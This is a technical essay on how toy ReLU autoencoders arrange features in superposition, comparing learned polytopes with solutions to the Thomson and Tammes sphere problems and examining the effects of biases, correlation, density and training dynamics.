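The negative half of this conjecture is too broad, because the equations behind it assume that every feature at an acute angle still causes some interference. In a regular nonagon, for example, the second neighbours are 80 degrees away, and a strong enough bias stops them from responding. Minimising the simplified formula with only the nearest neighbours included gives a length of about 1.62 and a bias of about −1.54. The second neighbours do not respond at these values, so leaving them out is valid. The derivatives with respect to the common length and bias vanish at this minimum,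 and by symmetry that is enough to make the nonagon a critical point too. Its loss is about 3.87, higher than that of an octagon or a heptagon that leaves out the remaining features.

The square is unusual because its neighbouring features are exactly 90 degrees apart and its biases are zero, so any small change can switch some interference on or off. If one gap widens by 3δ and the other three each shrink by δ, the energy rises by about 6δ². If instead one gap shrinks by 3δ and the other three each widen by δ, it rises by about 18δ². The slope is zero in both cases, so the square is a critical point, but the curvature depends on the direction of the change. The loss therefore has a first derivative at the square but not a second. The same is true when a bias changes, since lowering one bias from zero to −ε adds about 3ε² to the loss and raising it to ε adds about 9ε².

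Chen and colleagues list 18 families of critical points for six features in two dimensions. Fifteen of them are squares, which differ in how many of the four corner features never respond because their biases are too negative, and in for how many of the remaining two features the network outputs a constant guess. The other three families are the hexagon and two versions of the pentagon, one with a constant guess for the sixth feature and one without.

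### Features with constant values

The limit of seven directions depends on the values that active features take. If an active feature always has the value 1, the network can represent any number of features in two dimensions without making an error on inputs with one active feature. Suppose no two unit directions have an inner product above t, where t is at least 0 and below 1. Then set

λ = 1/(1 − t) and b = −t/(1 − t).

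The active feature's output is λ + b = 1, and every other output is at most ReLU(λt + b) = 0. This works because the output has to be correct at only one value of x. It doesn't work when x varies, because a negative bias and a longer direction change the slope of the output.

The required length depends on the two closest directions and decreases as they get farther apart. Among arrangements with equal lengths, the shortest directions therefore come from a solution to the Tammes problem. For regular polygons in the plane, the length grows roughly in proportion to the number of corners, from √2 for a hexagon to about 22.5 for a polygon with 100 corners.

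In an online write-up, Neubauer and Assis report that the best solution for six features in two dimensions is a hexagon with length √2 and bias −1, and note that it differs from the hexagon of Chen and colleagues. They quote Zhongtian Chen's explanation that the √2 hexagon lies on a boundary where the loss isn't analytic. But the two groups also used different data. Neubauer and Assis used features that are either 0 or 1, for which their hexagon has no error on inputs with one active feature. For values uniform between 0 and 1, their hexagon isn't a critical point, and its average loss is 0.083, compared with 0.048 for Chen and colleagues' hexagon.

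Longer directions cause larger errors when two features are active together. In the hexagon with length √2, suppose two features that are 120 degrees apart both have the value 1. Their outputs are both 2 − 1 − 1 = 0. The inactive feature halfway between them is the only one with a positive output, 1 + 1 − 1 = 1.

These errors limit how many features are worth representing at a given density. For independent features that are always 0 or 1, adding up the errors over all pairs gives the following losses to order p², before any retuning of lengths and biases:

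- hexagon: 36p²
- pentagon, one feature left out: p + 12p²
- square, two features left out: 2p + 2p²

The hexagon has the lowest loss up to a density of about 0.04, then the pentagon up to about 0.1, and then the square. Neubauer and Assis found a similar sequence in trained networks. Hexagons were best at densities up to 0.036, and a pentagon was best at 0.062. Pentagons and squares did about equally well at 0.108, and various four-cornered arrangements were best at 0.189. The agreement is only approximate evidence for the estimate because every input in their data had at least one active feature, which makes pairs of active features more common than in independent data.

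### Three and more dimensions

The formula for equal lengths and biases holds in any number of dimensions, and the bias can matter even more in three dimensions than in two. In an icosahedron, each direction has five neighbours at 63.4 degrees, with an inner product of 0.447, and is at an obtuse angle to the other six. With unit lengths and zero bias, the icosahedron's loss for twelve features is 12, twice that of an octahedron that leaves out six of them. If the lengths can change but the bias stays at zero, both have a loss of 6. With a bias of about −0.67 and a length of about 1.35, the icosahedron's loss falls to 1.60.

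So the best solution for twelve features in three dimensions leaves out at most one of them, because two omissions alone would add 2 to the loss. This doesn't prove that the best solution is an icosahedron. The icosahedron minimises every completely monotonic energy, but the potential V is not completely monotonic, since it is zero beyond a certain distance. The icosahedron is still a critical point at the best common length and bias, because its symmetry gives none of the twelve points a preferred direction to move in.

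Later theories for higher dimensions are less specific or address a different question. Ivanov and colleagues find that trained toy networks come close to using their full capacity. Like Scherlis and colleagues, they prove that at full capacity the directions split into tight frames, one for each eigenspace of WWᵀ. This result covers simplices, polygons and antiprisms, but it doesn't determine how many features the network represents. For example, in the plane, the pentagon, the hexagon and the pentagon with two features per corner are all tight frames. Shi and colleagues point out that geometric bounds restrict the possible arrangements without predicting which one training will produce.

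Ivanitskiy and colleagues study features that are either 0 or 1, in any number of dimensions and with several active at once. They use the same small negative bias to remove the overlaps and the same rescaling to bring active outputs back towards 1. But they require only that the active features, and no others, have outputs above zero, rather than looking for the arrangement with the smallest squared error, so the directions don't have to be an optimal arrangement of points. Their proofs cover random Gaussian directions as well as highly symmetric ones, provided few enough features are active.

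## Predicted arrangements compared with trained models

The calculations so far give the best arrangement for a given number of features in a given number of dimensions. Training also determines how many features go in each group, and gradient descent may stop before it reaches the best arrangement.

### The 400-feature experiment

In their main test, Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 400 features and 30 hidden dimensions. Within each network, all features had the same importance and density, and only the density varied between networks. As long as the features far outnumbered the dimensions, adding more features made no difference, and doubling the hidden dimensions doubled the number of features the network represented.

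The first measurement is the average number of dimensions per represented feature. The squared length is near one for a represented feature and near zero for a dropped one, so the sum of all squared lengths roughly counts the represented features. Dividing the 30 available dimensions by this sum gives the average. The curve of this average against density has plateaus at 1 and 1/2. In the networks on the 1/2 plateau, the features form antipodal pairs.

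The second measurement is the dimensionality Dᵢ of each individual feature. Its values form clusters, which Elhage and colleagues identify with tetrahedra (3/4), triangles (2/3), antipodal pairs (1/2), pentagons (2/5), square antiprisms (3/8) and features that the network has dropped (0).

The Dᵢ values do not cluster at 1, although the average number of dimensions per feature has a plateau there. On dense data the network behaves roughly like a linear one, keeping a 30-dimensional subspace of the 400-dimensional input, in any orientation. WᵀW is then close to a projection matrix P, whose diagonal entries add up to 30, so the average is about 1. But for a projection, Dᵢ equals Pᵢᵢ, which averages 30/400 = 0.075, so every feature is represented faintly and no feature has its own dimension.

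A fraction alone doesn't identify an arrangement. If k features fill d dimensions evenly, each has a dimensionality of d/k whatever shape they form, so the cube gives 3/8 just as the antiprism does. Telling them apart requires looking at which features overlap, since each direction forms acute angles with three others in a cube and with four in an antiprism.

### Hits and misses in three dimensions

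The table compares the clusters with the three sphere problems. The ReLU energies are for unit lengths and zero bias.

| Points | Thomson | Tammes | ReLU energy | Clusters in training | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | tetrahedron | tetrahedron | 0, also for many irregular arrangements | 3/4 | hit for Thomson and Tammes; ReLU energy undecided |
| 5 | triangular bipyramid | bipyramid, square pyramid and those in between | 0 for all Tammes solutions | 2/3 and 1/2, none at 3/5 | fits Thomson; the other two undecided |
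| 6 | octahedron | octahedron | 0, only for the octahedron | 1/2 | hit for all three |
| 7 | pentagonal bipyramid | pole and two triangles | 0.955 for the bipyramid, 1.060 for the Tammes solution | 2/5 and 1/2 | fits Thomson and ReLU energy; miss for Tammes |
| 8 | square antiprism | flatter square antiprism | 2.04 for the best antiprism, 2.67 for the cube | 3/8 | hit for all three, apart from the height |
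| 12 | icosahedron | icosahedron | 12 | none at 1/4 | miss for Thomson and Tammes |

The lowest energies in the table for seven and eight points come from comparing a few symmetric candidates, so a less regular arrangement could have lower energy. Sliding the two triangles of the seven-point Tammes solution along their axis reduces its energy to about 0.98, still above the bipyramid's 0.955.

Eight points give the most striking agreement. As Elhage and colleagues remark, the square antiprism is much less famous than the cube, and it is known in molecular geometry mainly because it solves the Thomson problem. The ReLU energy also favours it. In a cube, each direction has three neighbours with an inner product of 1/3, which gives a total of 24/9 = 2.67. In an antiprism with its squares at heights h and −h, each direction has two neighbours in its own square, with inner product h², and two in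 the other square, with inner product (1 − h²)/√2 − h². The energy is therefore

16 [ h⁴ + ((1 − h²)/√2 − h²)² ].

The ReLU energy is lowest at h ≈ 0.555, close to the height of 0.560 in the Thomson solution. It is 2.05 for the Thomson antiprism and 2.18 for the flatter Tammes antiprism.

The two bipyramids are weaker evidence. Any triangle and antipodal pair in perpendicular subspaces form a triangular bipyramid when we view their three dimensions together. A 30-dimensional network with one triangle and ten pairs therefore contains ten such bipyramids, but they are evidence only that the network contains triangles and pairs. The same applies to the seven-point bipyramid, which combines a pentagon and a pair. The absence of the Tammes solution for seven points is more informative. At unit length, its features would have dimensionalities of about 0.39, 0.42 and 0.45, and the reported clusters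 include no such trio.

### The effect of biases on the comparison

For eight features in three dimensions, with unit lengths and zero bias, a pentagonal bipyramid with one feature left out has a lower loss (1.955) than an octahedron with two left out (2) or an antiprism with all eight (2.04). These losses are scaled so that leaving out one feature adds 1. The antiprism has the lowest loss of the three only if the network can also adjust its lengths and biases, as it can in training.

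The next table uses the closed-form loss for one active feature, and the features in each orthogonal block share one length and one bias. Giving each feature its own length and bias could lower some of the losses.

| Features and dimensions | Arrangement | Unit length, zero bias | Best common length and bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 in 3 | pentagonal bipyramid | 0.955 | 0.24 |
| 7 in 3 | Tammes solution | 1.060 | 0.16 |
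| 8 in 3 | square antiprism | 2.04 | 0.31 |
| 8 in 3 | cube | 2.67 | 0.50 |
| 8 in 3 | pentagonal bipyramid, one left out | 1.955 | 1.24 |
| 9 in 4 | pentagon and two antipodal pairs | 0.955 | 0.24 |
| 9 in 4 | pole and two tetrahedra | 1.155 | 0.13 |
| 16 in 5 | half of the corners of a cube | 6.4 | 0.40 |
| 16 in 5 | icosahedron and square | 12 | 1.60 |

With a negative bias, the agreement with Thomson becomes stronger for the antiprism. For seven features, however, the order reverses, and the Tammes solution has the lower cost. It has twelve close pairs, each with an inner product of 0.21, while the bipyramid has five, each with an inner product of 0.31. Without a bias, the twelve smaller overlaps add up to more interference, but a negative bias removes a larger share of the interference from small overlaps than from large ones, including most of it from the small ones.

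A network with exactly seven features and three dimensions should therefore learn the Tammes solution if its data are sparse enough. The 400-feature experiment doesn't test this prediction, because its networks could put any number of features in each group.

### Why no icosahedron appeared

Twelve features in an icosahedron would each have a dimensionality of 1/4. The icosahedron's high energy at zero bias can't explain its absence, because a trained network can adjust its biases and the lengths of its feature vectors, and the icosahedron then gives a much lower loss than leaving features out.

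A network with far more features than dimensions should form the groups that lower the loss most per dimension. The third column below gives the reduction per dimension when one feature is active, again with the best common length and bias. The last column gives the share of inputs on which two or more members of the group are active, at a density of 0.1.

| Group | Dimensionality | Reduction in cost per dimension | Two or more active at p = 0.1 |
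|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 3/4 | 1.33 | 5% |
| Triangle | 2/3 | 1.50 | 3% |
| Antipodal pair | 1/2 | 2.00 | 1% |
| Pentagon | 2/5 | 2.38 | 8% |
| Square antiprism | 3/8 | 2.57 | 19% |
| Icosahedron | 1/4 | 3.47 | 34% |

If only one feature were ever active at a time, icosahedra would do better than every other group in the table. The most plausible reason they are absent is therefore that two or more of their features are often active together. At a density of 0.1, this happens on a third of inputs, and the icosahedron's long feature vectors make the resulting errors larger. These errors matter less at much lower densities, but larger groups may do better than the icosahedron there.

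Based on these numbers, pairs should give way to pentagons and then to antiprisms as the data become sparser, because each successive arrangement gains more per dimension but suffers more when its features are active together. Triangles and tetrahedra gain less per dimension than pairs and have more inputs with several active members, so this comparison gives no reason to expect them.

### Small blocks in thirty dimensions

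The networks had 30 hidden dimensions, but the shapes in them are solutions to two- and three-dimensional problems. Elhage and colleagues suggest that Thomson solutions in higher dimensions may often split into one-, two- and three-dimensional pieces. For example, the triangular bipyramid splits into a triangle and a pair of opposite points.

The computer searches of Ballinger and colleagues can be used to test this for charges. With nine points in four dimensions and the exponent m − 2, the best arrangement they found is a regular pentagon and two antipodal pairs, all perpendicular to one another, as the explanation predicts. With ten points in four dimensions, two perpendicular pentagons are among the best arrangements, but they tie with the midpoints of the edges of a four-dimensional simplex, an arrangement that doesn't split into perpendicular parts.

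The explanation fails with more points per dimension. The best arrangement of 16 points in five dimensions consists of the corners of a five-dimensional cube that have an even number of negative coordinates. Each point has an inner product of −3/5 with five others and 1/5 with the other ten, so no two points are perpendicular and the arrangement can't split into perpendicular groups. The same is true of the best 27 points in six dimensions, whose inner products are all −1/2 or 1/4. Cohn and Kumar proved that both arrangements have the lowest energy under every completely monotonic potential.

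Blocks do no better under the autoencoder's loss when one feature is active. For nine features in four dimensions, the pentagon with two pairs has the lower zero-bias energy of the two candidates in the table. But once the lengths and biases can vary, a single block has a lower loss. This block has one point at a pole and two tetrahedra at different heights, and Ballinger and colleagues conjecture that it solves the Tammes problem. For 16 features in five dimensions, the half-cube has a loss of 0.40, while an icosahedron and a square in perpendicular subspaces have a combined loss of 1.60.

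The analogy with charges therefore doesn't explain why the trained networks formed such small blocks. The other reason that Elhage and colleagues gave, that interference among many features at once increases the loss, fits the numbers better. At a density of 0.1, two or more of the half-cube's 16 features are active on 49 per cent of inputs, compared with 8 per cent for a pentagon. How much this increases the loss also depends on how strongly the features overlap, so we can't determine from the percentages alone the density at which the small blocks stop being best.

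### Sampling and training with six features

Training may not produce the best arrangement, even when that arrangement is known. Chen and colleagues studied this for six features in two dimensions, where the hexagon has a lower loss than the pentagon with one feature left out.

The researchers first used Bayesian sampling, which draws settings of the weights and biases at random instead of following a training path. It favours settings that fit a given set of training examples and aren't too large. For each number of examples, they generated ten data sets and drew 3,000 settings per data set. They sorted the settings by the number of corners in the outline of the six feature directions and the number of positive biases. Pentagons were more common than hexagons with fewer than about 600 examples, and hexagons became more common between 600 and 700.

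Singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics for models such as neural networks, predicts this change. For T training examples, the theory gives each type of arrangement a score, called its free energy:

F ≈ T·L + C·log T + c.

The arrangement with the lowest score dominates the samples. L is the loss, and C measures how precisely the parameters have to be set to achieve it. At the pentagon, the sixth feature's two coordinates and its bias can move without changing the loss. At the hexagon these three parameters are fixed, which raises C by 3/2, from 7 to 8.5. The constant c reflects the preference for small weights, and it is 3.62 for the pentagon and 6.38 for the hexagon. The losses of the two arrangements differ by 0.02055, so the scores are equal when

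0.02055·T = 1.5·log T + 2.75,

which gives T = 601. With less data, the pentagon's greater freedom outweighs its higher loss. (Below 400 examples, the researchers found it increasingly hard to classify the samples, so the comparison is only reliable above that number.)

Gradient descent behaved differently. In one set of 30 runs, Chen and colleagues started the networks very close to a square and trained them for 4,500 passes over 1,000 examples. Most never changed from one type of arrangement to another. In those that did, the loss had long plateaus separated by sudden drops. Some moved from one kind of square to another, and some from a square to a pentagon. In a second set, 400 runs started from settings that the Bayesian sampling had produced with only 100 examples. No network in either set moved from a pentagon to a hexagon, although this would have lowered the loss by about 30 per cent.

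The freedom that favours the pentagon in small samples may also trap gradient descent at the pentagon. Where the loss is flat in the sixth feature's three parameters, gradient descent doesn't move that feature towards a place in the hexagon. The researchers say only that the step from pentagon to hexagon may be possible but very unlikely at any given moment.

These runs don't show how often a network with ordinary random starting weights ends up at a pentagon. The first set began near squares to make transitions easier to observe, and the second began from samples that already resembled known arrangements. But Elhage and colleagues found training surprisingly difficult in two dimensions, much more so than in three. To get clean results, they trained each network several times and kept the run with the lowest loss.

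Larger networks also change in jumps during training. In one that Elhage and colleagues followed, all the features ended up in antipodal pairs, and the loss dropped suddenly when some features jumped from one dimensionality to another and swapped places. Tom McGrath's exact calculation for two features in one dimension suggests why, since the loss has two separate minima for some densities and importances. Training can reach the better minimum from far fewer starting points than the worse one.

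### Local minima in the Thomson problem

Charges can also get stuck in local minima, but they rarely do in the small cases relevant to the comparison. Ballinger and colleagues note that for five charges on a sphere under Coulomb's law, the square pyramid is a saddle point, so the charges can always move from it to a lower-energy arrangement. For 16 points in five dimensions, the only local minimum they found was the half-cube.

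The largest test used 27 points in six dimensions. Out of 100 million random starts, 99.97 per cent reached the optimum, which has an energy of 111. The remaining runs ended in four other local minima, with energies between 112.6 and 112.9. The search reached the rarest of these only ten times. Moving one point of the optimum to the opposite side of the sphere and letting all the points settle again produces this rarest minimum.

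Slow convergence is a separate problem. The nine charges in four dimensions always seemed to reach the pentagon with two pairs, but more slowly than in any other case in the survey. When the pentagon's points move slightly out of their plane in certain patterns, the energy changes with the fourth power of the displacement instead of the square, so the restoring force is extremely weak.

With many charges in three dimensions, local minima become very numerous. Calef, Griffiths and Schulz (2015), in *Estimating the Number of Stable Configurations for the Generalized Thomson Problem*, estimated that there are at least tens of thousands for numbers of charges approaching 200. This was probably far too low. Amore, Figueroa and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the energy landscape of the Thomson problem*, searched systematically up to 150 charges. They found 8,356 local minima for 147 charges,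 compared with 6,644 in an earlier study. Their results for 100 to 150 charges fit the formula

number of local minima ≈ 0.00017 · e^(0.1206·N),

which gives about 455,000 for 180 charges.

The arrangement with the lowest energy can be easy to find even when there are many local minima. With 150 charges, a search from a million random starts missed about half of the known arrangements but very often found the two with the lowest energy. Amore and colleagues describe finding the global minimum as relatively easy at these sizes, even though listing every minimum is infeasible.

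A force usually acts on a badly placed charge, but the loss may have no gradient for a feature that the six-feature network has left out. Counting local minima doesn't capture this difficulty, which comes from flat regions of the loss.

### Replications and a diffuse arrangement

Several groups repeated the original experiments soon after they appeared. Jeffrey Wu and Dan Mossing of OpenAI reproduced the clusters of feature dimensionality and the sudden jumps, and reported that doing so took little effort. Researchers at Redwood Research reproduced the plot of dimensions per feature. The clusters are therefore unlikely to be the result of a programming error, but the replications used the same kind of network and data as the originals.

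Tom Henighan and Chris Olah, two of the original researchers, later added that the clusters are often cleaner when training lasts longer and when more features compete for the available dimensions, especially in sparse data. Elhage and colleagues had warned that the geometry seemed "too elegant to be true" and might be partly specific to their toy model. In their survey, Shi and colleagues also treat the list of shapes as tentative and note that a different training objective or correlated data can produce other arrangements.

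Ivanov and colleagues also argue that tight frames that use a network's full capacity are stable end points of gradient descent. But the cube and the icosahedron are tight frames too, and they didn't appear, so the argument explains why the clusters lie at simple fractions better than it explains which fractions occur.

*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, the audit from July 2026, trained networks with 20 hidden dimensions and between 20 and 160 equal features, with three runs for each setting. With 20 features, each can have its own dimension, so superposition is unnecessary. Yet at a density of 0.01, about 82 per cent of the features seemed to share dimensions after 1,500 training steps, and none did after 8,000. Sparse features are rarely active, so the network has few chances to learn each one, and anyone repeating these experiments could mistake an undertrained network for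 one in superposition.

The audit's measure of dimensionality also differs from the original. Its denominator uses Wᵢ where Elhage and colleagues use the unit vector. This divides the result by ‖Wᵢ‖², making it smaller for features longer than 1 and larger for shorter ones. On dense data with 160 features, the audit's measure gives every feature a dimensionality of 1, for a total of 160 in a network with only 20 dimensions. The altered formula gives every feature a 1 for any projection matrix. By the original definition, the average would be about 1/8, so these features don't have dedicated dimensions.

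With 160 features at a density of 0.01, the network represented all of them, with an average squared length of about 1.40. The altered measure gave each feature a dimensionality of about 0.08. Multiplying by the squared length gives about 0.11 by the original definition, close to the 20/160 = 0.125 of an arrangement that uses every dimension fully. The audit describes this as diffuse sharing, in which each feature overlaps slightly with very many others.

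This arrangement is unlikely to come from another unfinished network, because the audit reports a low total loss of 0.136. Twenty antipodal pairs with the other 120 features left out would have a loss of about 0.40. Six icosahedra and two antipodal pairs would fill the same 20 dimensions and have a loss of about 0.31, even before counting errors from inputs with several active features.

The dimensionality of 1/8 does not show how large the groups are, since groups of 24 features in three dimensions would also give that value. But if the 160 directions form one evenly spread group, as the audit's description suggests, their inner products typically have a magnitude of only about 0.21. Almost half of the inputs have two or more active features, but any two of these would interfere with each other only a little. In that case, features that are often active together don't always force a network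 to form small groups, and the polytopes of the 400-feature experiment probably appear only in a limited range of densities.

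## Features that are correlated or unequal

Every pair of equal charges repels by the same law, and so does every pair of feature directions if the features are identical and independent. Features of real data are neither, since "December" often appears near "Christmas", other words almost never appear in the same text, and some words are far rarer than others. Each of these differences changes the force between feature directions, and the repulsion can become an attraction for features that often occur together.

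### How correlation changes the force

Suppose two features are always active together, with probability p, and their values x and y vary independently between 0 and 1. Both directions have squared length λ, their inner product is s, and the bias is zero. As long as both outputs are positive, the network reads the first feature as λx + sy. On inputs where the pair is active, the average squared error of this reading is

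(1 − λ)²/3 + s²/3 − (1 − λ)s/2,

and the second feature has the same error. The last term comes from the product xy, which averages 1/4. It lowers the error when λ is below 1 and s is positive, because a short direction makes the reading too low and the partner's contribution fills part of the gap. For a given λ, the best inner product is s = 3(1 − λ)/4. Two short perpendicular directions therefore attract each other until they reach this overlap. At λ = 1 there is no gap to fill, and the best angle is 90 degrees. A negative bias also makes readings too low, so it has the same effect as a short direction.

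Independent features also have a product term, but they are active together with probability p² instead of p, so the term drops out of the first-order energy.

Attraction matters most when space is short. Let two features share one dimension, each active with probability p and both with probability q. At zero bias, their combined loss is:

| Arrangement in one dimension | Loss | Always together (q = p) | Never together (q = 0) |
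|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite directions, length 1 | q/3 | p/3 | 0 |
| Same direction, length 1/√2 | p/3 − q/4 | p/12 | p/3 |
| One feature left out | p/3 | p/3 | p/3 |

Features that are never active together can take opposite directions without adding to the loss, however dense the data are. For features that are always active together, opposite directions are no better than leaving one feature out, while a shared direction cuts that loss to a quarter. The shared direction gives a lower loss than opposite directions once the partner is active on more than 4/7 of the inputs on which a feature is active (q/p > 4/7).

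When two correlated features share a direction, the network stores the sum of their values and loses the difference. Principal component analysis (PCA), a standard linear method that keeps the combinations of variables that vary most, does the same.

Giving the points charges of different signs and sizes can't reproduce these forces. Three features that are always active together can all attract one another, but three charges can't. Two charges attract only if their product is negative, and Q₁Q₂, Q₂Q₃ and Q₁Q₃ can't all be negative, because they multiply to (Q₁Q₂Q₃)², which is never negative.

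### Correlated and anticorrelated sets in two dimensions

Elhage and colleagues trained small networks on data with correlated features and on data with anticorrelated features. In a correlated set, all the features are active on the same inputs, but their values are independent. In an anticorrelated set, at most one feature is active at a time.

With two correlated sets of two features in two dimensions, the networks placed the members of each set at right angles. Four directions in a plane with no acute angles between them must form two antipodal pairs, so arrangements can differ only in which features are paired. The loss is 2p²/3 if the features in each pair come from different sets and 2p/3 if they come from the same set. With two anticorrelated sets, the networks instead placed the members of each set in opposite directions, which gives a loss of exactly zero. Pairing features across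 the sets would give a loss of p²/6, where p is now the probability that a set is active.

With three correlated pairs in two dimensions, the features in every pair can't be perpendicular to each other without interference from other pairs. The networks placed the six features in a hexagon, with correlated partners side by side. The table gives the loss per active pair when only one pair is active, with zero bias and the best common length for the represented features.

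| Arrangement of three correlated pairs | Loss per active pair |
|---|---|
| Regular hexagon, partners opposite | 0.417 |
| Two pairs with perpendicular partners, third pair left out | 0.222 |
| Triangle, each pair merged into one direction | 0.083 |
| Regular hexagon, partners side by side | 0.056 |

The best squared length in the last row is 2/3, so the readings are too low, and the overlap between partners helps to correct them. The partners also interfere less with their neighbours because their contributions partly cancel. The feature next to y on the far side from x, for example, receives a positive contribution from y and a negative one from x.

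This calculation covers only very sparse data. As Elhage and colleagues raised the density, the pairs merged one after another. None had merged at densities up to about 0.05, one had merged at 0.05 to 0.15, two at 0.15 to 0.2, and all three at 0.25 to 0.5. Above 0.5, the solution was close to ordinary PCA. They describe PCA and superposition as complementary strategies, with correlation favouring PCA and sparsity favouring superposition.

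Larger networks also tend to place correlated features at right angles. When a network represented two sets of ten correlated features in ten dimensions, it gave each set ten nearly perpendicular directions, although the two sets together were in superposition. With two sets of three in three dimensions, training usually produced an octahedron whose opposite corners belonged to different sets. If real networks do the same, the features active in any one context might hardly interfere with one another, and simple linear methods would work within that context.

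### Autoencoders trained on word occurrences

Prieto and colleagues tested the same kind of autoencoder on correlations from real text. After removing common function words, they took the 10,000 most frequent words in WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Each input covers 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs and has a 1 for each of these words that occurs in them and a 0 for each that doesn't. This gave about 1.6 million training inputs with known features.

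A smaller experiment used artificial data with twelve features, one for each month. Each input had a random position in the year, and months near that position were likely to be active. With fewer than six hidden dimensions, the ReLU network learned the same solution as a linear autoencoder and arranged the months in a circle. With six to ten dimensions, it placed months that rarely occur together in antipodal pairs. With twelve, every month had its own dimension.

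Six dimensions are exactly enough for twelve features without first-order interference, so the switch occurs where the bound of 2m implies it should. But with the default settings that Prieto and colleagues list, about four of the twelve months are active in a typical input. The data are therefore not sparse, and the agreement with the bound doesn't follow from an expansion in small p.

In a perfect circle, the linear solution gives each month a squared length of 2/12 = 1/6. A month that is active alone therefore gets a reading of 1/6. If the circle can represent the pattern of active months exactly, the other months supply the remaining 5/6. Prieto and colleagues call this constructive interference. Unlike merged pairs, the months stay distinguishable, because each one overlaps most with its neighbours in the calendar.

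They use this difference to define two kinds of superposition. Features with overlapping directions are in linear superposition if a linear decoder can recover them accurately, and in non-linear superposition if only a non-linear decoder can. Shi and colleagues adopt these definitions in their survey. An antipodal pair of sparse, independent features is in non-linear superposition, because the best linear decoder recovers only half the variance of each. A linear decoder's output has at most m independent dimensions, so linear superposition can hold more than m features only if the features are partly redundant.

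Both linear and non-linear superposition occurred in the networks trained on text. Prieto and colleagues required a decoder to explain at least half of a word's variance. By that standard, in a network with 800 hidden dimensions, the 522 most frequent words were in linear superposition and 4,073 others were in non-linear superposition. In a network with 1,000 dimensions, the months formed a circle along their two main axes, and a linear decoder explained 98 per cent of their variance. The months must also differ along other dimensions, since two would hardly be enough to recover twelve separate words that accurately.

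A single word can also depend on both mechanisms. The network barely responded to "Beatles" when it was the only active word, but explained more than half of the word's variance in real texts. Related words improved the reading in 81 per cent of the validation texts that contain "Beatles". When related words appeared without it, the negative bias and the ReLU suppressed the false signal they produced.

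Weight decay, which penalises large weights during training, favours the linear solution. Representing d features at unit length gives the weights a total squared size of about d, while projecting them onto m dimensions, as PCA does, gives a total of only m. In the text experiments, words with related meanings formed clear clusters at 200 dimensions. The clusters faded as the network grew to 800 dimensions, but returned when Prieto and colleagues added weight decay.

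Weight decay affects independent features of unequal frequency differently. Liu and colleagues found that strong decay makes the network leave out rare features until it represents roughly as many features as it has dimensions. Weight decay reduces the total squared length of the feature vectors whether the features are correlated or independent, but only correlated features can still be partly read from shared directions when their own vectors are short.

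A circle isn't proof of correlated features. Prieto and colleagues also trained a network to add numbers modulo 113, and it arranged the numbers in circles even though the inputs were uncorrelated. These circles represent sines and cosines that the network uses in its calculation. Keeping only the directions that represent them left the network 94 per cent accurate, and removing those directions reduced its accuracy to 3 per cent.

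### The stretched pentagon

Features can also differ in how often they are active. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with two hidden dimensions on five independent, equally important features. When all five had a density of 0.05, they formed a regular pentagon. When the researchers made one feature more frequent, the other four moved away from it, and when they made it rarer, the other four moved closer. Once it was about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the best solution changed abruptly to two antipodal pairs, with the rare feature left out.

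Changing the size of one charge would also stretch the pentagon, but it would never cause such a jump. *Electrostatic Equilibria on the Unit Circle via Jacobi Polynomials* (Johnson and Simanek, 2020) considers positive charges of any sizes on a circle that repel one another with a force inversely proportional to distance, and proves that each order of the charges around the circle has exactly one equilibrium, apart from rotations. Shrinking one charge therefore moves the others smoothly. As that charge approaches zero, the other four approach a square, and it stays halfway between two corners.

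The difference arises because the Thomson energy depends on the product of two charges, so a tiny charge has almost no effect, while the first-order loss depends on the sum of two features' densities, pᵢ + pⱼ. If one feature has density rp and the others have density p, each pair that includes it has weight (1 + r)p. This weight falls from 2p at r = 1 only to p as r approaches zero, because the frequent features still produce false readings of the rare one.

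At unit length and zero bias, halving a feature's density moves its neighbours from 72 degrees away to about 68, whereas halving a charge moves its neighbours to about 61. Even if the feature were vanishingly rare, its neighbours would come no closer than 63 degrees. The interference therefore has a lower limit, but the benefit of representing the feature shrinks in proportion to r, so leaving the feature out must be better once it is rare enough.

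Predicting when the pentagon gives way to two antipodal pairs is harder. At unit length and zero bias, the first-order loss puts the change at the point where one feature is only 1.06 times rarer than the others. With the best length and bias for the regular pentagon, it puts the change at about five times rarer, and at a higher ratio still if the pentagon can stretch. The measured value of 2.5 lies between these predictions. Inputs with several active features probably account for much of the gap. At a density of 0.05, nearly a fifth of the inputs that activate a given feature also activate at least one other, and these inputs cause larger errors in a pentagon than in two antipodal pairs.

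Elhage and colleagues confirmed that the jump occurs where the loss curves of the two arrangements cross. Both arrangements can exist on either side of the crossing.

### Whether a pairwise energy still predicts anything

The obvious way to generalise the Thomson energy is to give each pair of features its own potential. This pairwise energy is not exact for correlated features, even when the data are sparse. If features j and k are active together, both disturb the reading of feature i, and squaring their combined effect produces a term that depends on all three directions. In the hexagon of correlated pairs, with features at unit length, the false reading of a feature next to an active pair has a mean square of 1/48. Calculating the mean square for each partner separately and adding the two would give 1/12, which is four times too large.

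A freely chosen energy would also explain too much. *Algorithmic design of self-assembling structures* (2009) describes how to construct a potential whose minimum is a desired arrangement. It proves, for instance, that a decreasing and convex potential can make the regular dodecahedron the unique best arrangement of twenty points. A single potential for all pairs already allows this much choice, so fitting a separate one to each pair after training would only redescribe the weights.

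The energy can make predictions if its potentials come from the data alone. When 2m features form antipodal pairs of unit length with zero bias, and their active values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, each pair adds q/3 to the loss, where q is the probability that both its features are active. The best pairing therefore has the smallest sum of these probabilities, which we can calculate before training. This prediction agrees with the experiments on correlated and anticorrelated sets, and with the pairing of months that rarely occur together. It does not determine when the network will replace antipodal pairs with a circle or a merged direction, and Prieto and colleagues have no full theory of when each mechanism dominates.

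Symmetry in the data allows stronger predictions, at least for simpler models. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) studies word embeddings, vectors learned from how often pairs of words occur near each other. The learned vectors follow the main eigenvectors of a matrix of these co-occurrences. If the matrix entry for two months depends only on the time between them, the eigenvectors are sines and cosines, and the vectors for the months form a circle.

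Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, extended this result to other symmetries. For the months, the predicted and learned positions had an average cosine similarity of 0.96, compared with 0.35 when the labels were shuffled. For the 24 major and minor chords in Bach's chorales, 19 numbers captured 82 per cent of the variation in the co-occurrence matrix, and the predicted positions matched the learned ones with a similarity of 0.98. These are predictions because a few numbers measured in the data determine the positions of many points.

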